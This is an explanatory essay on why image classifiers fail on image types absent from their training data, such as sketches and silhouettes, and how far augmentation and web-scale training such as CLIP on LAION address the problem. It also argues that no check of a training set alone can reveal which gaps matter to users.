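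The comparison between texture and shape is less convincing, because the two treatments were not equally strong. By the team's measurements, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that they could only reduce each cue and that shuffling may create misleading edges. Their account also doesn't fully explain why networks fail on sketches. A clear sketch shows the form of an animal's parts, so a network that relies on local shape should do reasonably well on it. Perhaps what these networks learn about local shape depends on the shading and soft edges of photographs.

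Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection to the conflict test in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. The test's score ignores every image on which the network gives neither the shape answer nor the texture answer. A network that gives the shape answer for 8% of images and the texture answer for 2% therefore gets the same score as one that gives them for 80% and 20%. When Kim and colleagues tested ImageNet-trained CNNs with their full range of labels allowed, the networks gave the shape answer for only 4% of the conflict images and the texture answer for 21%. People also often disagreed about the textures.

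Kim and colleagues built a replacement for the conflict test that shows shape and texture in separate images and records how highly the network ranks the correct label. On this test, texture accounts for 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined response to the two cues, compared with 0.77 on the conflict test. But they chose classes with a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, or a distinctive texture, such as strawberries. The new test shows that ResNet-50 can use either cue when it is clear, but it is weaker evidence about which cue the network uses for a dog, which has both.

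Unaltered photographs provide some evidence that texture matters. For *ImageNet-X*, Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) had annotators compare each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs with three typical pictures of the same class and mark which of 16 factors differed, such as pose, lighting or texture. Photographs of objects with an unusual texture, such as a shorn sheep, were about twice as common among the errors of a vision transformer (a newer design that compares patches from across the whole image) as among the photographs overall. The same was true of partly hidden objects and unusual breeds. Unusual shapes were also among the harder cases for most models.

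Newer models still have trouble when only an outline remains. *BareBones* (Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora, 2026) tested 26 vision-language models, including several leading commercial models of 2025, on white silhouettes against black. Gemini 2.5 Flash named 84.6% of the objects in one set of colour photographs but only 17.1% of their silhouettes. Baranwal and colleagues attribute such losses to a dependence on texture. However, a silhouette also lacks colour, background and interior lines, and they shrank every silhouette to at most 200 pixels across. The loss also depends heavily on how much an outline reveals. On a set of thin objects, the open models averaged 47.5% on photographs and 46.5% on silhouettes.

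The same ResNet-50 design can rely much more or much less on texture and local detail depending on how people train it, so the claim that CNNs are inherently biased towards texture now looks too strong. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), ordinary image networks mostly followed texture on a new set of images in which shape and texture conflict, while networks trained with guidance from language moved towards shape. Networks with basic ImageNet training probably still use the overall form of an object less than people do, which would put them at a disadvantage on drawings.

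### Training on altered images

If a network depends on the wrong cue, an obvious remedy is to make that cue unreliable during training. Data augmentation does this by adding altered copies of the training images, for example recoloured, noisy or blurred ones, with the same labels.

In the dog and cat example, suppose the developer converts a random half of the training photographs to greyscale. A brown animal is still almost certainly a dog, so the weight for brown stays at 4.60. But grey is now weak evidence of a cat, because about half the dogs look grey too. A dog appears grey with probability 0.505 and a cat with probability 0.995, so the weight for grey shrinks from −4.60 to ln(0.505/0.995) = −0.68. Shape has a weight of 2.20, so the model now classifies every greyscale picture by shape, and its accuracy on them rises from 50% to 90%. Its accuracy on colour photographs falls from 99%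 to 94.5%, because it now also goes by shape for animals that really are grey. A real network could avoid much of this loss by checking whether the picture contains any colour.

If users upload sepia prints, in which every animal looks brown, the model calls every animal a dog because its weight for brown is still larger than its weight for shape. Its accuracy is 50%. Training on greyscale copies fixed the problem with greyscale pictures but didn't help with sepia ones.

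Experiments with noise have found the same pattern. In the 2018 comparison of people and networks, training on salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white specks) did not help networks recognise images with uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. Geirhos and colleagues also trained one network on every distortion in the experiment except uniform noise, and another on every distortion except salt-and-pepper noise. Both did well on the eight image conditions in their training, but scored only 11% to 14% on the type of noise left out. Guessing would give about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%. Geirhos and colleagues argue that nobody can train on every possible distortion, because there is no limit to their number.

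*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, 2021) measured how similar the alterations used in training were to the corruptions used in testing. Networks did better when the two were more similar. Several recent augmentation methods that had performed well on ImageNet-C did significantly worse on new corruptions chosen to be unlike those in that benchmark.

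Augmentation that helps with one kind of unusual image can also hurt with another. Idrissi and colleagues trained ResNet-50 repeatedly with different amounts of colour jitter, which randomly changes the brightness, contrast and colours of the training images. More jitter made the models less sensitive to unusual colours and brightness, but more sensitive to unusual poses. Blurring the training images helped with unusual textures but also hurt with unusual poses. Random cropping helped with poses and partly visible objects, but made unusual breeds and subtypes a larger problem.

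For these results, Idrissi and colleagues divided the error rate on images with a given factor by the error rate on all images. Suppose a model is wrong on 20% of images with unusual poses and 25% of images overall, a ratio of 0.80. If jitter cuts the overall error rate to 22% and leaves the pose error rate unchanged, the ratio rises to 0.91. The finding therefore shows that the error rate on unusual poses rose relative to the overall rate, which can happen without the models making more mistakes on those poses.

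Augmentation sometimes helps with changes that were not included in training. When Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on both ordinary and repainted photographs, it improved on 13 of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, none of which was part of its training. Hermann and colleagues found that colour distortion alone raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, from 22.4% to 28.1%, with no loss on ordinary photographs. Adding blur, noise, larger crops and longer training raised it only to 30.5% and cut accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.6% to 71.1%. Altered photographs can therefore make up a little for the lack of sketches in training, but even the most accurate of these networks got about 70% of the sketches wrong.

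Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) report a stronger exception in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*. Newborn babies see a blurred, low-contrast and weakly coloured world, and their vision improves over the following years. Lu and colleagues used measurements of human sight from birth to age 25 to degrade training images in the same way, heavily at first and then gradually less. On the conflict test, a ResNet-50 trained this way on 1.5 million images went by shape in 90% of the decisions that matched either shape or texture, compared with 34% after ordinary training. The gradual improvement in contrast mattered most, and presenting the same alterations in random order worked less well.

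The conflict test has the weaknesses described above, but the method also did well on other tests. One uses images of natural scenes with simple shapes hidden in their arrangement. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with the new method identified 36.2% of these shapes, compared with 8.7% after ordinary training and 21.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much larger model. Networks trained this way were also more resistant to image corruptions and adversarial attacks.

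The versions that depend most on shape lose some accuracy. One that balanced the two aims had a shape score of 83% and was about four percentage points less accurate on ordinary photographs. Another had a shape score of 70% and was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network (65.0% compared with 63.0%). People still chose which properties of the images to vary, but the benefits extended well beyond blurred, faded or low-contrast pictures.

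Another option is to train a generative classifier, which learns what images of each class look like as a whole and picks the class under which a new image is most probable. An ordinary classifier can ignore everything except the few cues that separate the classes. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports that generative classifiers did better than ordinary ones under several realistic shifts between training and test data, and that their developers did not have to name the misleading cues in advance. This approach could help where an ordinary network has neglected shape altogether, but it would not help the dog and cat recogniser, which already uses both of its cues in the best way for the training photographs.

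## Does training on huge collections of web images remove the problem?

Training on web images has greatly reduced the loss of accuracy on drawings, mostly because the web contains so many drawings. When researchers removed the drawings from a web collection and trained a new model on the remaining photographs, its accuracy on drawings was less than half the original model's. But large models also do well on some artificial distortions they have probably rarely seen, so web data may make models somewhat more robust in general.

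### What made CLIP better at drawings

One of OpenAI's smaller CLIP models correctly labels 63.4% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with about 76% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. But the CLIP model does better on drawings and other renditions. It correctly labels 42.3% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch and 69.2% of the renditions in ImageNet-R, as Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues report in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). ResNet-50 scored about 22% and 36% on the same two datasets.

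CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways at once. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, examined five possible causes of its robustness:

- the number of training images
- the kinds of image among them
- the use of captions in training instead of class labels
- the use of text prompts to classify images after training
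- the contrastive loss, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart

They ruled out the number of images as the explanation because training on fewer photographs of the same kind had not changed effective robustness (accuracy beyond what a model's standard test score predicts).

To test the effect of captions, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained some networks to match the photographs to this text and others to predict the photographs' usual class labels. Both kinds had about the same effective robustness, far below CLIP's. Starting from CLIP's own text network, already trained on 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

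Another experiment kept the web images and removed most of the language. Fang and colleagues took a network that had learned, from about 15 million Flickr images without captions, to give similar embeddings to two altered versions of the same picture. They then trained it further on class labels for the 1.7 million images whose text named exactly one ImageNet class. This network reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions.

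Changing the prompts raised effective robustness only when it lowered accuracy, and contrastive losses added little or no robustness to networks trained on ImageNet. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from the kinds of image in its training set. The caption experiment is weak evidence on its own, because the caption-trained network labelled only 31.5% of ImageNet photographs and 2.7% of sketches correctly. The Flickr experiment supports the conclusion better, because the network trained without captions nearly matched CLIP.

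The choice of website also matters. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on six web sources, including Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo agency Shutterstock. No source was best on every test. Models trained on Shutterstock did best on sketches, while those trained on Reddit were the most robust to objects in unusual settings.

When Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on equal numbers of images from Flickr and from LAION, a public collection of captioned images from across the web, its robustness was between that of models trained on either source alone. This was true whether they used 15 million images in total or all 30 million. Adding a large new source can therefore make a model less robust to a particular shift than training on the best source alone, although it may still raise accuracy.

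### Removing near-copies of the test images

Fang and colleagues did not identify which property of the web images helped. One possibility was that the collections contained the test pictures or close copies of them. ImageNet-Sketch came from a Google image search, so other people collecting images from the web could easily have picked up the same drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near-duplicates of 3.1% of its sketches in a version of LAION with about 400 million images, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set.

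CLIP did better on sketches that resembled images in its training set. It correctly labelled about 35% of the sketches least like its training images, and up to 69% of those with near-duplicates in the set. Researchers then removed the training images most similar to the sketches and retrained CLIP to find out how much this resemblance contributed to its accuracy.

For each sketch in the test set, the team found the ImageNet training image whose embedding was closest to the sketch's, then deleted every LAION image whose embedding was even closer. This left LAION no more similar to the test set than ImageNet was. The team had started with about 200 million LAION images, after removing duplicates, and deleted 8.3 million of them. A separate run for ImageNet-R deleted 5.7 million.

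Accuracy fell only slightly, from 50.2% to 44.8% on the sketches and from 72.9% to 69.5% on the renditions, relative losses of about 11% and 5%. An ImageNet-trained network with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to get only about 14% of the sketches right.

This is good evidence that most of CLIP's success did not come from near-copies of the test images. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged that they had deleted individual images rather than a whole image type, so millions of drawings remained. They had not tried to remove all sketches, partly because it was unclear whether to count things like tattoos or small drawings on objects in photographs.

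### Removing all the drawings

A year later, a partly different team took on that harder task for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They built a domain classifier, a network that sorts images by how they look rather than what they show. To train and test it, they hand-labelled 19,000 random LAION images and 12,000 images from the ImageNet and DomainNet test sets.

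They called an image natural if it kept fine texture, as photographs do, and a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified. They labelled collages, photographs with large drawn elements and images that were mostly text as ambiguous.

The team wanted a training set of photographs with as few drawings as possible, even if this meant discarding many good photographs. They therefore set the classifier's threshold so that 98% of the validation images it accepted as natural really were natural. At that threshold, it accepted only 41% of the natural images. From about 200 million LAION images, the team obtained 57 million photographs, named LAION-Natural, and used a second classifier to obtain 16 million renditions, named LAION-Rendition.

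By this strict count, at least 7.9% of the LAION images were renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training images. The 2023 study's reduced training set was still at least 6.4% renditions. Several test sets also mixed photographs and renditions, so the team removed photographs from the rendition tests and renditions from the photograph tests.

They then trained the same CLIP design from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned tests.

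| Training set (57 million images each) | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million photographs and 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one percentage point. Because the training sets were the same size, the difference must come from the kind of image. The random sample contained perhaps 4.5 to 8 million clear renditions, yet it did nearly as well as the set with 13 million. A few million renditions may be enough to produce most of the gain, although the many ambiguous images in the random sample probably also helped.

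Adding more photographs did not close the gap when Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison with training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. At every size, the photograph-only model was roughly 40% as accurate as the model trained on random web images on most of the cleaned rendition tests. They expect the same at larger scales, and the steady ratio supports this, but they did not test collections of billions of images.

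The true accuracy without any renditions may be lower than 17.8%, because some may have been wrongly accepted into LAION-Natural. If 2% of its images were wrongly accepted, about a million were not clear photographs, and the error rate on a separate set of labelled images was closer to 5%. But photographs did teach the models something about drawings, since models trained on more photographs needed far fewer added renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

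On photographs of objects in odd positions or settings, the model trained only on web photographs had about the same effective robustness as models trained on the full mixture of web images, and more than networks trained on ImageNet. The variety of web photographs helped with these unusual photographs, but little of the benefit carried over to drawings. CLIP's high scores on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R are therefore largely the result of domain contamination by the drawings in its training set.

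### Learning sketches from other image types

A training set is more likely to lack some kinds of drawing than all of them. It might have photographs, paintings and clip art but no pencil sketches, or sketches of some objects and not others. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested such cases by adding different parts of DomainNet to a set made up almost entirely of photographs. They kept the training sets similar in size and always tested on the same sketched categories.

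| Training images | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5% |
| Photographs, and sketches of other DomainNet categories | 19.2% |
| Photographs and four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Photographs, four other styles, and sketches of other DomainNet categories | 28.1% |
| Photographs, four other styles, and sketches of objects outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
| Photographs, all five other styles, including sketches of the tested categories | 44.3% |

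Training on clip art, paintings, infographics and quick game drawings closed about 43% of the accuracy gap between the photograph-only model and the one trained on sketches of the tested categories. A developer can therefore collect many other types of image to reduce the damage from a missing type without knowing which type it is. But the model trained on this mix was still 14 points less accurate than the one trained on the sketches.

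Surprisingly, adding sketches of other DomainNet categories slightly lowered accuracy. All the DomainNet categories were possible answers in the test, but the model had seen sketches of only some of them. Kempf and colleagues suspected it had learned that a sketch always shows one of those. They therefore used sketches of objects that were not possible answers, and accuracy rose to 36.9%.

The animal recogniser could develop the same fault. If its developers train it on photographs of all three animals but sketches only of cats and horses, it may learn that a sketch is never of a dog. Sketches of chairs and cars could be safer, because they would teach the model about pencil lines without linking those lines to cats and horses. Checking only that a training set contains sketches would miss this problem.

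The results also suggest why the 2023 deletion experiment reduced CLIP's accuracy so little. CLIP could still learn what beagles look like from photographs and what sketches look like from drawings of other things. The ability to combine the two is called compositional generalisation. Kempf and colleagues think this ability could be the main reason accuracy held up, but they say they have not excluded other explanations.

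A model trained on DomainNet rarely recognised objects in Quickdraw, the dataset's style of quick game drawings, if it had seen them only in other styles. Its training data included Quickdraw pictures of some categories and pictures of all the categories in other styles, such as photographs, paintings and sketches. It correctly labelled 50.7% of Quickdraw pictures in the categories it had seen in that style, but only 1.7% in the rest.

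Kempf and colleagues first suspected that the captions, half of which named the style, had led the model to keep Quickdraw pictures apart from the rest. After they removed the style names and retrained the model, the final embeddings of Quickdraw pictures lay closer to those of other images, but accuracy on the unseen categories fell to 0.7%.

They then compared how the network produced those embeddings. For each category and style, they identified the neurons with the largest effect on the network's answer and the earlier neurons that most influenced those, and they called these connected neurons a circuit. If the circuit for a clip-art dog overlaps with the circuit for a photographed dog, what the network learns about one can help it recognise the other. Quickdraw circuits were less similar to those of the other styles (0.218 on a similarity measure) than the other styles' circuits were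 to each other (0.268). The network seems to have learned a partly separate way of recognising Quickdraw pictures that did not help it recognise objects it had never seen in that style.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation, and the difference in circuit similarity is modest. Kempf and colleagues did not test whether making the circuits more alike improves accuracy.

In Kempf and colleagues' study, both CLIP and ordinary classifiers became more robust as the team added image styles to the training data, but CLIP stayed ahead. They suggest that CLIP's richer captions may be the reason. The variety of images still appears to matter most, though captions may also help.

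### Distortions that the web should not contain

Removing an image type from a web collection requires access to the collection and enough computing power to train a new model. LAION-C, the benchmark that Li and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes the opposite approach. It keeps the models as they are and tests them on six distortions chosen to be so artificial that the web should contain few examples:

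- Mosaic rebuilds the photograph from small tiles, each of them another picture of similar colour.
- Glitched shifts horizontal strips of the image and separates its colour channels.
- Vertical Lines redraws the image as bent vertical line segments.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with overlapping circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers covers it with patches from other images.
- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

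Each distortion has five strengths. Li and colleagues applied them to ImageNet photographs in 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, and tested 58 vision models. They also tested 19 people in a laboratory, collecting 11,400 answers.

The best model and the best person did about equally well on Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical Lines, although people beat every model on the strongest Vertical Lines images. On the other three distortions, the best model did much better. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues had found that people did much better than networks on almost every distortion they tried. Models and people still tended to make different mistakes, so the models' higher accuracy does not mean they recognise the objects the way people do.

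This counts as success on unfamiliar images only if the distortions were new to the models. Li and colleagues give three arguments that they were, each comparing LAION-C with the older ImageNet-C, whose distortions include blur and noise.

For the LAION-C paper, researchers searched LAION for the names of older distortions, such as blur and noise, and for related terms, and easily found similar pictures. This is good evidence that blur and noise are no longer new to models trained on web images. It does not show that the LAION-C distortions are absent from LAION. Photographic mosaics, glitch art and pictures covered in stickers all exist on the web, even if they look different from the test images.

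Models also scored much lower on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 categories. But models are likely to do badly both on types of image they have never seen and on familiar types with most of the object hidden, so low accuracy alone doesn't show that a type is new to them.

Their third argument uses a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images, which compares the average and spread of their embeddings. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C, which supports the claim that LAION-C is less typical of the web. But the embeddings came from a CLIP model, and a few thousand pictures like those in LAION-C would barely change the average of a huge collection.

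Li and colleagues strengthened the case by taking a large model trained on about two billion LAION images and fine-tuning it on 336,000 ImageNet training photographs with the six distortions added.

| Test images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
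| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Undistorted photographs | 99.8% | 99.2% |

After fine-tuning, average accuracy on the distorted images rose from 57.2% to 87.7%. The images therefore contained enough information to identify most of the objects, and hidden objects do not fully explain the earlier low scores. The large gains also suggest that the model had learned little about these distortions from the web. Li and colleagues caution that the fine-tuned model may rely on peculiarities of the distortions that a person would not use.

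The evidence shows that these distortions were less familiar to web-trained models than blur or noise, and probably rare in their training data. It does not show that any of them was completely missing.

### Why both results can be right

CLIP loses more than half its accuracy on drawings when its training set contains none, while the best models match people on distortions they have hardly seen. These results are compatible because the two studies made different comparisons. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared a model trained without an image type with one trained on it. Li and colleagues mainly compared models with people, who also found the distorted images hard. When Li and colleagues compared a model before and after training on the distortions, they too found a large gap, about 30 points on average.

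People are much better at recognizing objects in clear drawings than in photographs covered in stickers, so a model can match people on an unfamiliar distortion and still do much worse than they do on an unfamiliar style of drawing.

LAION-C images also differ from sketches. Each one is a distorted photograph, and most of the distortions leave some of the photograph's colour, texture or outline. A model that has learned many cues can use whichever ones remain. A sketch has little of a photograph's texture or shading, so a model trained only on photographs has fewer cues it can use.

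The tasks and models also favour higher scores on LAION-C. Models tested on LAION-C choose among 16 broad categories, while the rendition tests have between 200 and 1,000. The best models on LAION-C were larger than the small CLIP models in the LAION-Natural experiments, and many had trained on far more images. Nobody has trained one of these larger models on photographs alone, so part of the difference in results could still come from scale.

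### Frontier models

By 2026, the leading vision-language models could describe most everyday images, but there is little evidence about how they handle image types missing from their training data. One 2026 benchmark, OODBench, is named for "out-of-distribution" data, meaning data unlike what a model was trained on. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 92.0% on familiar cases to 65.1% on the hardest unfamiliar ones, and Gemini's from 91.1% to 63.5%. Questions took the form "Does this image contain a dog?", so guessing would give 50%. The ten models in the benchmark's main comparison date from 2024 and early 2025.

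However, all its images are ordinary photographs from standard collections of everyday scenes and street views. Lin and colleagues used two other models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to decide which cases were unfamiliar. Each model scored how well an image matched the name of an object in it, and flagged the case if the score was below a threshold or if the name of something else scored higher. The hardest cases are those that both models flagged.

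The mathematics behind the score shows what it measures. Let x be an image and c the name of an object. For an ideally trained model, the score is

S(x, c) = τ log[p(x, c) / (p(x) p(c))] + b(x),

where τ is a constant and b(x) depends only on the image. The logarithm is large when seeing the image makes the name much more likely than usual. A close-up of a dog makes "dog" far more likely, while a street scene with a small dog at the edge barely changes its probability, because few people would mention the dog in a caption. The street scene gets a low score for "dog" even if the training set contained millions of similar photographs.

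OODBench is therefore a useful test of whether models notice small, partly hidden or unexpected objects, which could be dangerous for a self-driving car to overlook. But it is weak evidence about image types missing from training data. Asking Gemini to reason step by step raised its accuracy on the hardest cases to 73.5%, although the same instruction lowered GPT-4o's. Gemini's training data had not changed, so missing data cannot be the whole reason for its errors. The choice of scoring models seems to matter less, since GPT-4o's accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points when Lin and colleagues replaced them with others that also match images to text.

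Lin and colleagues also asked the models to count objects and compare the counts. Accuracy was lower on the unfamiliar cases, but it was also poor on the familiar ones, where Gemini counted correctly in 58% of cases and GPT-4o in 48%. Because the models often miscount even in familiar cases, a counting error on an unfamiliar image does not show that the training set lacked images of that kind.

Tests with drawings address the question more directly. The silhouette test described earlier found a severe loss in Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model from 2025. *What Sketches Tell Us about LVLMs* (Utintu, Bourouis and colleagues, 2026) measured whether a model's internal attention pointed to the right part of an object when the model was asked where, for example, the handle was. Accuracy fell substantially from colour photographs to greyscale and then to increasingly sparse sketches. But sparse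 sketches also contain less information, so the loss may not come from a lack of sketches in training.

The same study shows that a high score on questions about drawings doesn't always mean that a model can read drawings. Utintu and colleagues gave nine models a sketch, the name of the object and a shuffled list of its parts, and asked in which order a person had drawn them. Three small commercial models, GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, closely matched the human order. But when the team blanked the sketch, removed it or replaced it with another, the results indicated that knowledge of the drawing order came from the language side of the models.

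Newer models do fairly well on a wide range of images. *MarrBench* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 54 classic vision tasks, some with microscope images, aerial views and pictures of industrial defects. The models had to examine each image and then write a program that drew the answer, such as the outline of every cell nucleus. The program itself had no access to the image. Gemini 4 Argon scored 65.2 out of 100, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 60.2.

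All ten models scored 14 to 36 points higher at identifying roughly what was in an image than at drawing it accurately. Tang and colleagues did not test whether any of the image types was missing from training, and developers seldom disclose enough about their training data for outsiders to find out. A low score on cell nuclei could mean that a model has seen few microscope images, or only that it cannot place an outline precisely by writing code.

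## Can a training set show what is missing from it?

No procedure can find every gap in a training set that will matter to its future users. The images do not come with a list of image types, and they do not determine how people will later use the model. Statistical methods can estimate how often new images from the same source will be of an unseen type, but not how often images from a different source will be.

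### No agreed list of image types

Software testers can check coverage without making a list by hand, because a program's code already contains a finite list of statements. A tool records which statements run during the tests. If 480 of a program's 500 statements run, the tool lists the other 20.

A folder of colour photographs has no equivalent of that code. It contains pixel values and labels, and nothing in it marks "pencil sketch" as an empty category. To report that sketches are missing, a procedure needs a definition of a sketch from elsewhere, such as a person, a written standard or a model trained on other images. It can then report only the gaps that this source can describe.

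Statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that its tests run, also can't reveal code that programmers forgot to write. If a calendar program has no rule for leap years, its tests can still run every statement, and a coverage tool will report 100% coverage. In the same way, examining the images in a training set doesn't reveal a type of image that was left out.

A list of everything absent would not help either, because it would never end. The animal recogniser's training set lacks sketches and handwriting, as well as X-ray scans, woodcuts, thermal images and photographs taken through a wet window. Yuille and Liu (2018), in *Deep Nets*, argue that the set of real-world images is infinitely large, so it is hard for even a huge dataset to represent it. They point out that datasets for self-driving cars almost never contain babies sitting in the road. They also describe a network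 whose score for detecting a sofa in a computer-generated room ranged from 0.1 to 1.0 depending on the camera's position. Someone listing image types could easily leave out camera angle, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of properties listed.

Even a property that everyone agrees on, such as brightness, has no natural boundaries. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the test photographs of CIFAR-10 in steps. A network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%. No feature of the images determines the step at which they become a new type. Guérin and colleagues conclude that anyone who builds a test set of out-of-distribution images has to make subjective choices, and Yang and colleagues likewise define the distribution according to the application. The researchers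 who removed drawings from LAION had to make such choices about tattoos and collages.

### One training set, two uses

Suppose the company sells its animal recogniser to a wildlife park, where visitors upload only photographs, and to a school, where 20% of the uploads are handwritten words. The lack of handwriting in the training set is harmless at the park but could cause errors on the school's handwritten uploads.

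A check that reads only the training set has the same input in both cases, so it gives the same answer. That answer is wrong for the park if it reports a serious gap and wrong for the school if it doesn't.

Making the check random doesn't help. If it reports a serious gap with probability q, it is wrong for the park with probability q and wrong for the school with probability 1 − q. These probabilities add up to 1, so the check is wrong at least half the time for at least one customer. More computing power would not change this, because both customers would still have the same training set.

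Both customers could learn from the check that the set contains no handwriting. But the set also contains no woodcuts or X-rays, and neither customer could tell from the training images which of these absences matters.

Information about how the model will be used solves this problem, and a little can be enough. If 20% of the school's uploads are handwriting, a random sample of 20 uploads has a 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, chance of including none. Someone still has to look at the uploads and notice that handwriting differs from the training images.

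### Missing images and wrong answers

Networks trained on colour photographs cope much better with greyscale copies than with sketches, so a complete list of missing image types would not show which ones a model fails on. A useful check also has to predict how the model will behave on each type.

Guérin and colleagues formally separate these two ideas by defining a model's scope as the set of images it labels correctly, {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) is the true label. The scope depends on the model, while the training distribution depends only on the source of the images. An unfamiliar image can therefore be inside the scope, and a familiar one can be outside it, as were 127 of the 50,000 images used to train one of their networks.

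They then asked how much a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would help. They combined three standard collections of familiar images with 27 sets of unfamiliar ones and tested two network designs on each combination. Because they knew where every image came from, they could simulate a detector that always identified its origin correctly. In at least half of the tests with new classes, this detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors were on familiar images. It did worse when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or pixelated versions of known classes, where it also rejected many images that the network had labelled correctly. The percentages depend on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar images, but both kinds of mistake would occur in any realistic mix.

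Knowing exactly what the new images look like is not enough to predict a model's accuracy on them either. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves this for someone who knows the full distribution of training images and labels, and the full distribution of new images without their labels. That person can work out an arbitrary model's accuracy on the new images only by making assumptions strong enough to determine the rule that links those images to their labels.

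A small example shows why. Suppose half the animals in the training photographs are dogs and half are cats. Of the dogs, 90% are brown, and of the cats, 40% are. All the others are grey. A model that calls every brown animal a dog and every grey one a cat is right 75% of the time. In a new set of photographs without labels, 80% of the animals are brown. There are at least two possible explanations:

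- **The rule linking colour to species is unchanged (covariate shift).** A brown animal is still a dog with probability 0.45/0.65 = 69.2%, and a grey one is still a cat with probability 0.30/0.35 = 85.7%. The model's accuracy is 0.8 × 69.2% + 0.2 × 85.7% = 72.5%.
- **The mix of species has changed (label shift).** If 90% of dogs and 40% of cats are still brown, 80% of the animals must now be dogs. The model's accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%.

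The unlabelled photographs are the same in both cases, so choosing between 72.5% and 84% requires labels or an assumption. Sketches are even harder, because a training source that never produces sketches doesn't show how the rule applies to them.

Practical estimates are possible if the assumptions roughly hold. Garg and colleagues' method uses the model's confidence. Suppose the model is wrong on 10% of held-out photographs. The developer finds the confidence level that 10% of those photographs fall below, then runs the model on unlabelled images from the new source. If 35% of these fall below the same level, the estimated error rate is 35%. Across many kinds of shift, including ImageNet-R's renditions, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like every such method, must fail on some shifts. It also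 needs a sample of the new images, so it cannot estimate errors on a type of image that nobody has collected.

### Distance from the training images

A check might avoid naming image types by measuring how far a new image lies from the training images. A photograph of 150,528 numbers is a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions. The convex hull of a training set is every weighted average of its images, with weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. For three points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the triangle between them. A prediction for a point inside the hull is called interpolation, and one for a point outside is called extrapolation. Many researchers have assumed that neural networks are good at interpolation and poor at extrapolation, which would make the hull a natural boundary for what a training set covers.

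Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that this boundary is useless for images because almost every new image lies outside it. They cite a theorem about N points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point lies inside the hull tends to 0 if N is below 2^(d/2)/d and to 1 if N is above it. The formula gives about 11 trillion points for d = 100, and a number with more than 22,000 digits for a full photograph. *On the expected number of facets for the convex hull of samples* (2024) finds that the hull also needs exponentially many points to cover new samples from several other kinds of distribution.

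Real photographs are not spread evenly through a ball, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested standard datasets. In one experiment, they took the 512-number embeddings from an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 and kept only a few of the numbers, chosen at random. The table gives the share of test images inside the hull of their own training set.

| Dataset | 10 numbers kept | 20 numbers kept | 30 numbers kept |
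|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

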